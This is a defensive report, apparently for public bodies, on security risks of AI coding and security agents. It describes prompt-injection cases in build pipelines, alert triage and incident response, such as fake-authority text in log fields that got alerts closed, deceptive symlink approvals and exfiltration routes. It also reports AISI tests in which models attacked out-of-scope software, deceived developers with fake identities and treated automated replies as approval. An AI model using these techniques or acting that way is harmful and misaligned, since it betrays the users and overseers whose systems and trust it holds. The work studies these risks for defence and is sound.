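An attacker who compromises an agent on a laptop gains one person's access, whereas a build pipeline may hold the credentials used to release software to all its users. Microsoft (2026) lists what the temporary machine that runs a pipeline may receive, depending on how the organisation set it up: the repository's contents, a token for acting on GitHub, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services. If an agent on that machine reads issues or pull requests, a member of the public can write text that the agent will read on the same machine that holds those credentials.

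Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University demonstrated the problem in April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, they hijacked three vendors' agents with text in pull request titles, issues and comments, and sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub itself. Two of the agents started automatically when the text arrived, while the third, Copilot, started only after somebody assigned it the issue.

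The security company Novee followed in August with attacks on the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue from an untrusted person was enough to start the attacks.

| Disclosure | Agent | What the researchers achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Code Security Review | Ran commands and extracted credentials | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one tool |
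| April | Gemini CLI Action | Obtained a full API key | Added warnings to the system message |
| April | GitHub Copilot Agent | Searched for secrets and got past the network firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation |
| August | Claude Code | Ran commands, read files and stole GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Issued several patches |
| August | Gemini CLI | Stole credentials, with a route to tampering with released software | Changed how pipelines come to trust a folder |
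| August | Codex | Kept hostile instructions alive from one stage of a workflow to the next | Separated the stages in its own repository and documented the risk |

The April fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings but left the Gemini agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic had removed one tool instead of granting only the tools a security review needs. He thought the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

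Google later went further and fixed two faults in how Gemini CLI behaved in pipelines, which are described in its advisory, republished in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The tool automatically trusted every folder and loaded settings from it, even when the folder contained a stranger's changes. In a mode that runs tools without asking for approval, it also ignored the detailed list of permitted commands, so a team that listed one harmless command was allowing all of them. Version 0.39.1 requires an explicit decision to trust the folder and applies the list in that mode too. Each team still has to review its own workflows, and a team can still declare the folder trusted with a single setting and keep processing strangers' text.

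The Codex case is a pipeline version of the self-modification problem. One stage of the workflow could write to AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions, and later stages read it. An attacker who influenced that stage could therefore influence the later ones. OpenAI fixed this in its own repository but could not fix similar workflows that other organisations had built.

A sandbox may also cover fewer tools than its owner believes. In Claude Code's GitHub action, Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed credentials from its environment, but Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could still retrieve an Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed the flaw within a week of the report, in version 2.1.128. Microsoft's researchers had first had an advanced model attack the product from the outside for an hour, and it found nothing they could use.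 They found the flaw only after they gave the model the action's source code and directed its work themselves. A public body should therefore not treat a clean result from a short external test as strong evidence that a product is secure.

These are all researchers' demonstrations, but an attacker had already used the same route against a real product. In February 2026 somebody put a prompt injection in the title of an issue filed with Cline, a coding agent. Cline used Claude in a pipeline to sort incoming issues. The attacker stole a token for publishing Cline's package and released an unauthorised version. The attacker got this credential through the injection, whereas in the Amazon Q, Nx and Miasma incidents the attacker had a credential before any AI assistant became involved.

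A body that follows only the public vulnerability catalogue would have a poor picture of these problems. *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, on the security blog trackr.live, notes that Microsoft's finding received no CVE number, and relays a report that none of the three vendors assigned one for the April findings. Google published its advisory on 24 April, but the catalogue entry for a malicious settings file in the same versions was published on 24 June, according to *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. That entry has a severity of 10.0 out of 10 under the current scoring system and 7.8 under the previous one, so whether an organisation that immediately patches everything above 9 would do so here depends on which score its software imports.

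### Old approvals that still count

*Permission creep* is the gradual build-up of permissions that nobody removes. A *stale* "allow" decision still applies after the reasons for it have changed. Both can arise even if every approval was correct when it was given.

Joint guidance on AI agents from several national cyber-security agencies illustrates the danger with a procurement agent. A council could create a similar problem gradually. Suppose its agent starts by reading suppliers' emails and summarising their bids. Before an audit, somebody gives it access to the contracts archive, and nobody removes that access afterwards. Later it gets permission to raise small purchase orders because staff are tired of retyping them. An officer also tells it always to allow messages to registered suppliers, when the register holds a dozen firms, all vetted by the council. A year later the council opens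 registration to anyone.

A newly registered firm can send a bid containing hidden instructions, and the agent that reads it can open old contracts, send their prices to the firm and raise an order. No one decided that an unknown firm should be able to cause all of this. The officer who approved messages to suppliers was thinking of the firms on the register that day, but the system stored a permission to message any firm on the register, including those added later.

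Claude Code contained a technical version of the same mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) says that the agent's web-fetching tool treated all of huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models where anyone can publish files, as approved in advance. From version 0.2.54 until Anthropic's fix in 2.1.163, the agent could fetch an attacker's files from the site without a permission prompt, even when the user had restricted its tools. An attacker who had injected instructions could secretly send data out through the site's download counts.

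Underhill gives this CVE number for Novee's attack on Anthropic. The catalogue entry covers only the hidden channel and does not mention running commands, so anyone who read only the entry would underestimate the attack. GitLab's copy of the advisory credits Novee with the report and adds that users on automatic updates already had the fix. Organisations that test updates before installing them, as many public bodies do, would have had to install it themselves.

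Coding agents quickly accumulate standing approvals. A developer who has confirmed the same test command 20 times will gladly tell the agent not to ask again. That approval covers the command's name, but the tests it runs change with every pull request. An attacker who can alter the tests doesn't need a new approval, though some attacks target remembered permissions directly. An inventory of the agent's permissions made at purchase will therefore be incomplete a few months later, unless someone repeats it and removes permissions the current work doesn't need.

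### Exceeding the task with no attacker involved

An agent can go beyond its user's wishes without reading any hostile text, by using whatever access it has to get round an obstacle. For example, an agent that cannot reach a test database might find the password for the live one in a settings file and use that instead. The password would let it in, and the user, who wanted the task done, may never have said which databases were off limits.

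AISI measured a much more serious form of this behaviour in September 2026. It gave OpenAI's models a security exercise in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities, used them to deceive the simulated project's developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. When AISI reworded the instructions to confine the exercise to named systems inside the local environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

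AISI tested Astra before its release, without a connection to the real internet, and switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which would make it more likely to try an unusual approach. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often a coding agent will attack somebody during ordinary work. The comparison between models is more informative, and it does not support the assumption that a newer and more capable model will keep to its task better.

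Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Public bodies that leave agents running overnight should look closely at this behaviour, because an unattended agent may well get a canned answer, and a rule that it must ask first achieves nothing if no person is there to refuse.

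In an earlier AISI evaluation, the agents had a real internet connection. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, and that AISI had again disabled the classifiers. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went too far, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet without those safeguards. He has a point, and SecurityBrief UK notes AISI's caution that nobody could buy the models in that configuration. A public body's agent will normally have its classifiers on, but it may also have a live internet connection and real credentials, neither of which the September simulation included.

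AI agents can also breach public bodies' own systems. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured whether the model could break into a network it had been told to attack, so it did not produce a newer figure for how often a model leaves its scope. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI is tightening how it grants internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an agent while it acts, and reviewing its evaluations so that containment does not depend on the model's behaviour.

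## What changes when the assistant does security work?

A public body can reduce how much hostile text its coding agents read, for example by keeping them away from bug reports submitted by strangers. It can't do the same for a security assistant, which has to read what attackers write when it examines suspect code, phishing messages and records of attempted break-ins.

Attackers write more of those records than most people expect. A web server logs the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. A login system logs the username somebody tried, even if the login failed. Each of these fields can hold a sentence addressed to a language model. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that delivery takes the attacker no effort, and that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to get it dismissed. Decoys, the fake resources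 that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that an intruder can write text on a decoy and expect a defender to read it.

Some attackers already write text for AI tools to read. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) cites a malware sample containing a request that AI tools report finding no malware. Deleting such text before the model sees it is risky, because the text may be the evidence the assistant is supposed to find.

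The likely harm depends on what the assistant does with the material:

| Use | What it reads | Harm specific to that use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Source files, documentation, packages | It runs a program that it should only have read |
| Triaging alerts | Log fields, emails, file names | It marks a real attack as harmless, and no analyst looks at it |
| Carrying out responses | Alerts and the evidence behind them | It disables the wrong accounts, cuts off healthy machines or weakens defences |

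### Reviewing code: the Friendly Fire experiment

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack on coding agents doing a security review. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, they took a copy of geopy, a public software library for looking up places on a map, added hostile files and asked each agent to "perform security testing" on the result.

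| Product | Versions | Models | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto-mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

Both modes are forms of automatic approval. The Hacker News (2026) describes the products as stock installs with that mode switched on.

Both agents ran the attacker's program on the host machine without asking the user. The added files made the program look like a routine part of the project's own security checks. Milanov and Khlaaf had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in some runs Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. When an assistant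 points out something suspicious, a buyer should therefore check whether it then stopped.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is. Milanov and Khlaaf report repeating it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. They did not try to break out of a sandbox or take over further machines. They also did not test the modes in which a person approves each command, and they doubt that those modes would help much because of other people's research into tired and over-trusting reviewers. The wording of the request may also matter. "Security testing" can reasonably include running a project's checks, so an instruction to read the code and run nothing might have produced a different result.

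The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI of the attack, although it fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws. Neither the brief nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* includes a reply from either company.

Infosecurity Magazine got an outside opinion from Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI. He agreed that a better model would not remove the weakness, but disputed that the result counts against defensive AI in general. He blamed a common arrangement that gives one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to guard it. The experiment supports this narrower reading, because it tested only that arrangement. A reviewer that could read files but not run them could still miss a flaw or write a misleading report, but it could not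 have launched the program.

### Triaging alerts: attacks that disappear

An organisation's monitoring systems produce far more alerts than its analysts can read, and most are false alarms. A triage assistant closes the ones it classifies as harmless. An attacker who can influence that decision can get a real alert closed without making the assistant run anything.

In a demonstration, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue put instructions in the name fields of a failed login. An AI model's summary then reported the wrong computer and network address, pointing to an unrelated payroll workstation. An analyst who relied on the summary would have investigated the wrong machine. Microsoft, whose Windows system accepted the long names, decided the issue did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix. The consultant used a monitoring system he had recreated and did not test Microsoft's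 Security Copilot.

Few published tests quantify this kind of attack, and those few use synthetic logs, simulated networks or purpose-built agents rather than a commercial product in a working operations centre. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a test across a real company's systems, but the abstract gives no figures.

Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini, an older, fairly small model, 120 malicious log entries for each combination of attack, defence and task. When the task was to label an entry as malicious or benign, direct orders to ignore previous instructions never worked. False claims to speak for the security team worked in 68% of cases with a basic prompt and in 15% when the prompt marked every field as untrusted data.

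Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text imitating the system's own formatting succeeded in 96% of cases with the basic prompt, and in 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. The manipulated summaries left out the attack or played it down but hardly ever called it benign, so a check for wrong labels would have missed almost all of them.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested newer models on a simulated corporate network and found that they can dismiss real attacks without any prompt injection. Earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite then closed every alert for 17 of them, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. Both models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but a supplier that advertised only this reduction would be leaving out the dismissed attacks.

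Adding fixed hostile phrases to the logs led flash-lite to close only one more case and Gemini 4 no more. Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, saw only the verdict and tried again. Among the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% closed at the first attempt and still 17% within four, though only 24 attacks were left to try. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised the activity.

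Marking a field as data does not solve this problem, because a false explanation is still data that the assistant has to assess. A human analyst would also have to decide whether to believe it, and would probably check with the operations team. If a supplier tests its product only with crude commands, the product could get a nearly perfect score and still be vulnerable to a plausible false explanation.

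Further training can make triage worse. Canale trained a small model with a reward scheme that gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack, against 0 and 0.5 for sending them to an analyst. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns more on average whenever

1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, which means *p* < 0.4.

The scheme therefore rewards closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. In all six training runs, the share of alerts that the model wrongly closed for attack types it had not seen in training rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale describes the reward scheme as a likely but unproven cause. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced the share to 13%. A public body whose supplier retrains the product should ask for results on unfamiliar attacks after each retraining.

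Canale got much better results by restricting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only when it reported high confidence. In three simulations, the system detected 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of these, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned for, and restricting the model does not help detect attacks that raise no alert.

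### Investigating incidents and carrying out responses

An assistant that responds to incidents can change the systems it protects. If an agent acted automatically on a false summary like LevelBlue's, it might disconnect the payroll workstation while the real attack continued elsewhere. An attacker with no permission to disable an administrator's account could try to make the assistant do it, which would be privilege escalation if it worked.

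Nakajima, who works on incident response at NTT Data, demonstrated prompt injection attacks on an investigation agent. An MCP server connected the agent to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from an organisation's computers and can run commands on them. Hostile text in the evidence made the agent report that it had found no threat, or accuse a legitimate program. The text could also make the agent use Velociraptor's privileges to run an attacker's program, reach a second machine and send data out.

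He measured only the attack that hid the threat, with 50 trials for each combination of model and request:

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a fixed output format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

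The analyst's wording made a large difference here, unlike the developer's wording in the AIShellJack study. Nakajima credits the fixed output format, but the detailed request also set out steps and asked for reasons, and either may have helped. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority still succeeded in 33% of cases when the model was limited to a fixed set of labels, a higher rate than when the fields were marked as untrusted without that limit. A public body shouldn't rely on an output format alone, or on analysts phrasing every question carefully during an emergency.

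Nakajima also found that a restricted Velociraptor role would prevent the agent from taking over machines but would not stop it from hiding evidence or blaming the wrong program. Reducing an assistant's authority limits what it can damage but does little to make its conclusions more accurate, and people may use their own authority to act on those conclusions.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that could read cloud logs and run repairs. This is IT operations work, but a response assistant has a similar combination of tools. When their instructions allowed repairs, the agents issued the attacker's exact command in between 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B), with GPT-4o at 52.5%. When told to investigate without making repairs, every model except Llama issued the command in fewer than 2% of runs, while Llama still did so in 30%.

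Shah's software intercepted the commands, so they did no damage, and he did not test any production agents. Llama also tried dangerous commands in 44% of runs on harmless logs, which suggests that it treats almost any text about a repair as an order. Sonnet 4.6's score of 0% means only that it never issued the planted command. It attempted other dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the runs with hostile logs.

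Filters sold to detect prompt injection performed poorly. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 hostile texts and Google's caught none, while Amazon's did not inspect tool results. Shah reports that the filters detected the same texts when the log formatting was removed. A supplier's detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform in security work unless the supplier measured it on realistic logs.

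Cleaning logs according to their structure may work better than relying on detectors. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues attacked IT operations agents through monitoring data, succeeding 90% of the time on average against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and getting past three detectors. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), cleaning the data this way blocked such attacks without hurting normal performance.

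### How Security Copilot gets its permissions

Microsoft's Security Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it. Its own roles, owner and contributor, let people open the product and manage its settings but do not give them access to security data. Security Copilot gets that data through plugins, which connect it to other services, and each Microsoft plugin requires the user to hold a suitable role in the service behind it. For example, a contributor who wants to see incidents in Microsoft Sentinel, a product that collects and analyses logs, still needs a role such as Microsoft Sentinel Reader.

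Microsoft promises that the product "doesn't go beyond the access you have". This limit stops staff from using it to get round their own permissions, but it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. An attacker who steered the assistant with a phishing message could in principle reach whatever email, devices and identity records a senior analyst's plugins cover.

Shared sessions are an exception to the rule about access, because a colleague who receives a link can read the full results without having access to the service the results came from. Both people must belong to the same organisation's Microsoft environment and have access to Security Copilot.

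Security Copilot also includes agents that can run on a schedule. An administrator can give an agent permissions by creating a separate identity for it or by connecting it to an existing user's account, in which case it inherits that user's access while it runs. The separate identity is currently available only for agents that Microsoft built. It is usually the better choice, because a public body can give the agent only the access its task needs and can tell its actions apart from a person's.

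An assistant with a separate identity can still have broad privileges. The security company Compass Security notes that agent identities can hold administrative roles and group memberships. Several identities may also depend on the credentials of one shared template, so anyone who stole those credentials could affect them all.

In a document on one group of six agents, Microsoft says that none takes an action that can't be undone and that three change the status of alerts or incidents. Anyone can reopen a wrongly closed alert, but only after realising the mistake, and the attacker keeps whatever they took in the meantime. Microsoft also says in the same document that agents do not support plugins, but its overview describes plugins as a way to extend them, so a buyer will have to check the product as configured.

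Microsoft's general description of the product mentions classifiers that detect indirect prompt injection and reports "strong protection rates" in adversarial tests, but doesn't give the rates. It also says the product isn't currently designed for certain government cloud environments, so some public bodies will first need to check whether theirs is one of them.

### The Australian Signals Directorate's advice

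The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's national cyber security agency, favours using AI for defence, with conditions. In its May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, it expects AI to help organisations prioritise risks, detect threats and vulnerabilities, respond and recover faster, and spend less time on repetitive work. Its examples include a code reviewer that notices missing input checks that conventional tools would probably miss, and a model that links several minor weaknesses into a serious route of attack. These examples illustrate what AI might do and are not measured results.

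The Directorate wants a person to approve high-impact actions and any action that changes a system's state. It would allow autonomous actions only if they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also tells organisations to add safeguards when they feed logs into AI systems, and to test products in their own environment under realistic conditions, including malicious activity. Organisations should also rehearse how they would continue their defence if the AI fails or an attacker compromises it.

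The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had left a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's systems. It noted that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for that test. It still thought AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but warned that their combination of autonomy, tools and privileges creates openings for prompt injection and privilege escalation. It advised starting with well-defined, lower-risk uses and extending an agent's autonomy and privileges only as confidence grows. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, advises against using agents in cyber defence at all.

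In triage, it can be hard to know when that confidence is justified. In one of the Directorate's May examples, an operations centre comes to trust its platform to suppress false positives and pass important alerts to analysts. But analysts who see only those alerts will not see the attacks the platform suppressed, so they could come to trust it while it makes the errors that Canale measured. They would also have to check a sample of the closed alerts.

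## What do vendor documents assume without saying so?

Vendors seem to write their security pages for a developer on a laptop with an open internet connection and the latest version of the product. A public body may run the product on a closed network, in a build pipeline or through another company's cloud, where some of the vendor's statements can be false. Eight assumptions of this kind are worth raising with a vendor before purchase.

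Vendors do disclose many limitations. Anthropic, for example, says on its security page for Claude Code that it does not audit any MCP server for security, and that a project's own MCP file doesn't list every server a session can load. It recommends virtual machines for work with untrusted content and concedes that no system is immune to every attack. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group and found that all three vendors had taken care to protect the agents' configuration files from changes during a session. Detailed pages also give critics more to quote, so a vendor that publishes less may just be harder to check.

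### The user can judge whether a folder is trustworthy

Claude Code shows a trust prompt when a developer starts it in a new folder, and it saves the answer. The prompt appears before the agent has read the files, and very often before the developer has read them.

*TrustFall*, by Utevsky of the security company Adversa AI, showed in May 2026 that a folder can be dangerous to trust even if it contains very little. The test repository defined an MCP server and included a settings file that approved it. When the developer pressed Enter at the trust prompt, Claude Code started the server as an ordinary program with all of the developer's permissions. The model was not involved. Gemini CLI and the command-line agents from Cursor and GitHub behaved the same way, and all four tools preselected the option to trust the folder.

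The products differed in what they told the developer first:

| Command-line agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's prompt was more informative before version 2.1. It warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it included an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers switched off. The newer prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Utevsky writes that it no longer mentions code execution. That is slightly overstated, because the prompt includes the statement that Claude will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". But "here" is misleading, because an MCP server can read files anywhere in the developer's account, and nothing in the prompt indicates that a program is about to start.

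Utevsky tested version 2.1.129, and Anthropic has released many versions since. Anthropic's current security page mentions a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, but some sessions skip that prompt. Adversa has published a harmless version of the test, so a public body can check whether a project can still approve its own servers.

When a developer approves a folder, the tool saves that approval and applies it to whatever the folder contains later, including changes the developer downloads months afterwards. A decision that was sound at the time can therefore become out of date. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that researchers raised this with three vendors in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as informational, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". A buyer should find out what an approval covers and whether the tool requests approval again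 when somebody changes a file that can start programs.

### The dialog shows what will happen

Anthropic advises people who work with untrusted content to review commands before approving them and to verify changes to critical files. That advice only works if the approval dialog names the file the agent will change.

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes six products that failed in this respect. Wiz's test repository contained a symbolic link, which looks like a file in the folder but leads to a file somewhere else. The link had the name of a harmless settings file but led to the list of keys that can be used to log in to the developer's machine. An agent that followed the project's setup instructions added an attacker's key to that list, and the attacker could then log in without a password.

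| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An offer to undo the change, after the agent had made it | Fixed |
| Augment | No dialog | Acknowledged the report, no fix |
| Claude Code | A dialog with the harmless name | Called it outside its threat model, though current versions warn the user |
| Cursor | A dialog with the harmless name | Fixed |
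| Google Antigravity | A dialog with the harmless name | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the agent had made the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix |

In several of these products, the model had detected the problem. Claude Code's reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a configuration file for the developer's command line, but the dialog showed only the harmless name. The harness writes the dialog, so a model better at detecting such problems would not have helped the person who had to decide.

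ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. Still, a vendor should be able to confirm that its tool's dialogs show where a link leads, and that the tool writes nothing to disk before the user answers. A public body can test both with a link to a harmless file.

### Vulnerability or intended behaviour?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report within a day. It argued that the scenario fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Utevsky received a similar answer. In Anthropic's view, a developer who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's whole configuration.

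This position has some justification. Developer tools have long run code from the projects people open, and somebody who runs an unfamiliar project's tests by hand takes much the same risk. A vendor also has to limit its responsibility somewhere, or it becomes responsible for everything in a malicious project. Anthropic has applied its limit fairly consistently. When Claude Code started a project's MCP servers before the trust prompt appeared, Anthropic fixed it as a vulnerability (CVE-2025-59536). It also published an advisory about a symbolic link that let the agent write outside its sandbox. GhostApproval used the same trick, but to get past a user's judgement rather than a technical barrier.

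Plaskett found it hard at first to tell which attacks vendors regarded as their problem. He concludes that users are generally responsible for the environment the agent runs in and for any malicious folder they choose to trust. Vendors are responsible for anything that runs before the user grants trust, for protecting files outside the project folder, and for making sure sandboxes and network limits work. GhostApproval fits both descriptions, because the user trusted a malicious folder and the agent then changed a file outside it. Plaskett also quotes a description, apparently from a vendor's bug-report rules, of flaws in which a permission prompt shows something other than what will run. GhostApproval looks like an example, although the quoted text includes a reference to an exclusion for some settings.

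The main objection to Anthropic's argument is that consent requires accurate information. This seems right, since somebody who approves a change to one file has not agreed to a change in another. Wiz says it has no definitive answer to the wider question of whether a tool should protect users from deceptive projects.

Utevsky accepts Anthropic's boundary and disputes only whether users know what they are agreeing to. He also finds it inconsistent that users see a red warning, with "No, exit" preselected, if a project tries to switch off Claude Code's permission checks, but a project could approve its own MCP servers with no such warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the extra warning is additional protection. Utevsky's argument is stronger, because a malicious MCP server does its damage as soon as it starts, whereas a project that switches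 off the checks does damage only if the model then does something harmful.

Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz's table lists a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42, and Wiz doesn't explain why its tests showed no warning. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onward warn the user. Customers now have a protection against something Anthropic doesn't class as a vulnerability, but no promise that Anthropic will keep it. Anthropic removed the more informative trust prompt in version 2.1.

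Vendors also disagree about how to treat the same kind of flaw. On Windows, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.90 could run a program before the trust prompt appeared if an attacker had planted it in a repository under the name of a system utility. Anthropic fixed this. Hyrax's *AI Coding Agent Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that researchers found the same kind of flaw in other products, and that GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity, OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable", and Google gave no date for a fix. These details need confirming because Hyrax sells code review, is reporting second-hand, and links the flaw to a CVE number that AWS uses for a different one in Kiro.

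When a vendor calls a reported security problem "intended behaviour", it leaves the risk with the customer. A public body should therefore ask which kinds of bug report the vendor accepts and which security reports it has closed as intended behaviour, then make someone responsible for each risk the vendor has left with the body.

### The workspace is a real boundary

Vendors often describe an agent's limits in terms of the workspace, the project folder where it starts. Anthropic states that for Claude Code's file tools, this boundary "is a permission prompt". The boundary applies in Manual mode, where the developer approves actions. Even then, an approved command can write anywhere the developer's account can.

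A sandbox enforces the limit properly, but Plaskett found in May 2026 that the command-line version of Claude Code left it off by default. On Windows it was available only through WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows, so a public body with ordinary Windows laptops may not be able to switch it on. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools for reading and editing files rely on permission checks instead, and the MCP servers in Utevsky's test ran with no sandbox.

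Cursor's desktop application turned its sandbox on by default on a Mac. The agent could then write files and run programs within the workspace, and contact a default list of trusted sites, without asking the user. Some of these sites, such as GitHub, let anyone publish, so an attacker could use them both to give the agent instructions and to collect stolen data.

Sandboxes have also had flaws. Plaskett lists six sandbox escapes that vendors have addressed: three in Cursor, two in Claude Code and one in Codex. These counts can't be used to rank the products, because they depend on how hard people looked and how much each vendor published. But the escapes are a reason for a buyer to check each tool (shell, file editing, web access, MCP servers) and ask what enforces its limits on the operating system the buyer's staff use. If a tool's limit is enforced by a dialog, it depends on somebody reading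 that dialog.

### A person is present

Anthropic describes five of Claude Code's safeguards against prompt injection as they work in Manual mode. For example, the agent asks before running a command it can't fully analyse and before most network requests. But interactive sessions now start in auto mode, Claude Code's form of automatic approval. Anthropic states both facts on the same page but doesn't connect them. An organisation can turn auto mode off, but manual approval also has a weakness, because people sometimes approve requests without reading them.

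In a build pipeline, nobody is there to see a trust prompt. In an August 2026 version of the page, Anthropic stated that non-interactive runs disable trust verification. In the current version, it says only that the prompt appears "in an interactive session", so readers have to infer that non-interactive runs skip verification.

Utevsky tested this using Anthropic's official GitHub action on a repository that Adversa controlled. The action switches on a project's MCP servers automatically, so one file in the branch was enough to start a program with the pipeline's access. Within seconds, the program sent the researchers the pipeline's environment variables, including a dummy secret they had planted. Anthropic's argument about consent depends on the trust prompt, which doesn't appear in a pipeline. Since Google's April fix, Gemini CLI at least requires somebody to declare the folder trusted.

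Utevsky recommends running Claude Code in pipelines only on changes that a person has already reviewed, and without access to production credentials. The vendor should be able to list every safeguard that depends on a user's answer, and explain whether the product stops or continues when nobody can answer.

### Central settings apply on every machine

An administrator can block the TrustFall attack on developers' machines with managed settings, which the organisation controls and a project's files cannot override. Anthropic says these settings apply on every machine "your organization deploys it to", or where a user signs in with the organisation's account. They therefore do not cover a contractor who signs in with a personal account on a personal laptop.

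Machines that should have the policy can also run without it. By default, Anthropic explains, Claude Code behaves as follows:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The first download of the central settings fails | The session continues without them and shows a warning, though settings installed on the device still apply |
| A later download fails | The session uses most of the last saved copy |
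| The organisation reaches Claude through certain other providers | Claude Code skips the download |
| A device has both downloaded and installed settings | Claude Code uses the downloaded ones and, with some exceptions, ignores the others |
| A developer uses a cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Settings installed on the developer's device do not apply |

The row about other providers will matter to public bodies that buy AI services through an existing cloud contract. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* names Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. A body that uses one of these can install the settings on each device instead. Anthropic considers this more secure because the operating system can stop users from editing them.

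An administrator can also prevent Claude Code from starting if it can't download fresh settings, and Anthropic can impose a similar requirement on some accounts. But developers then can't start the tool when Anthropic's server is unreachable.

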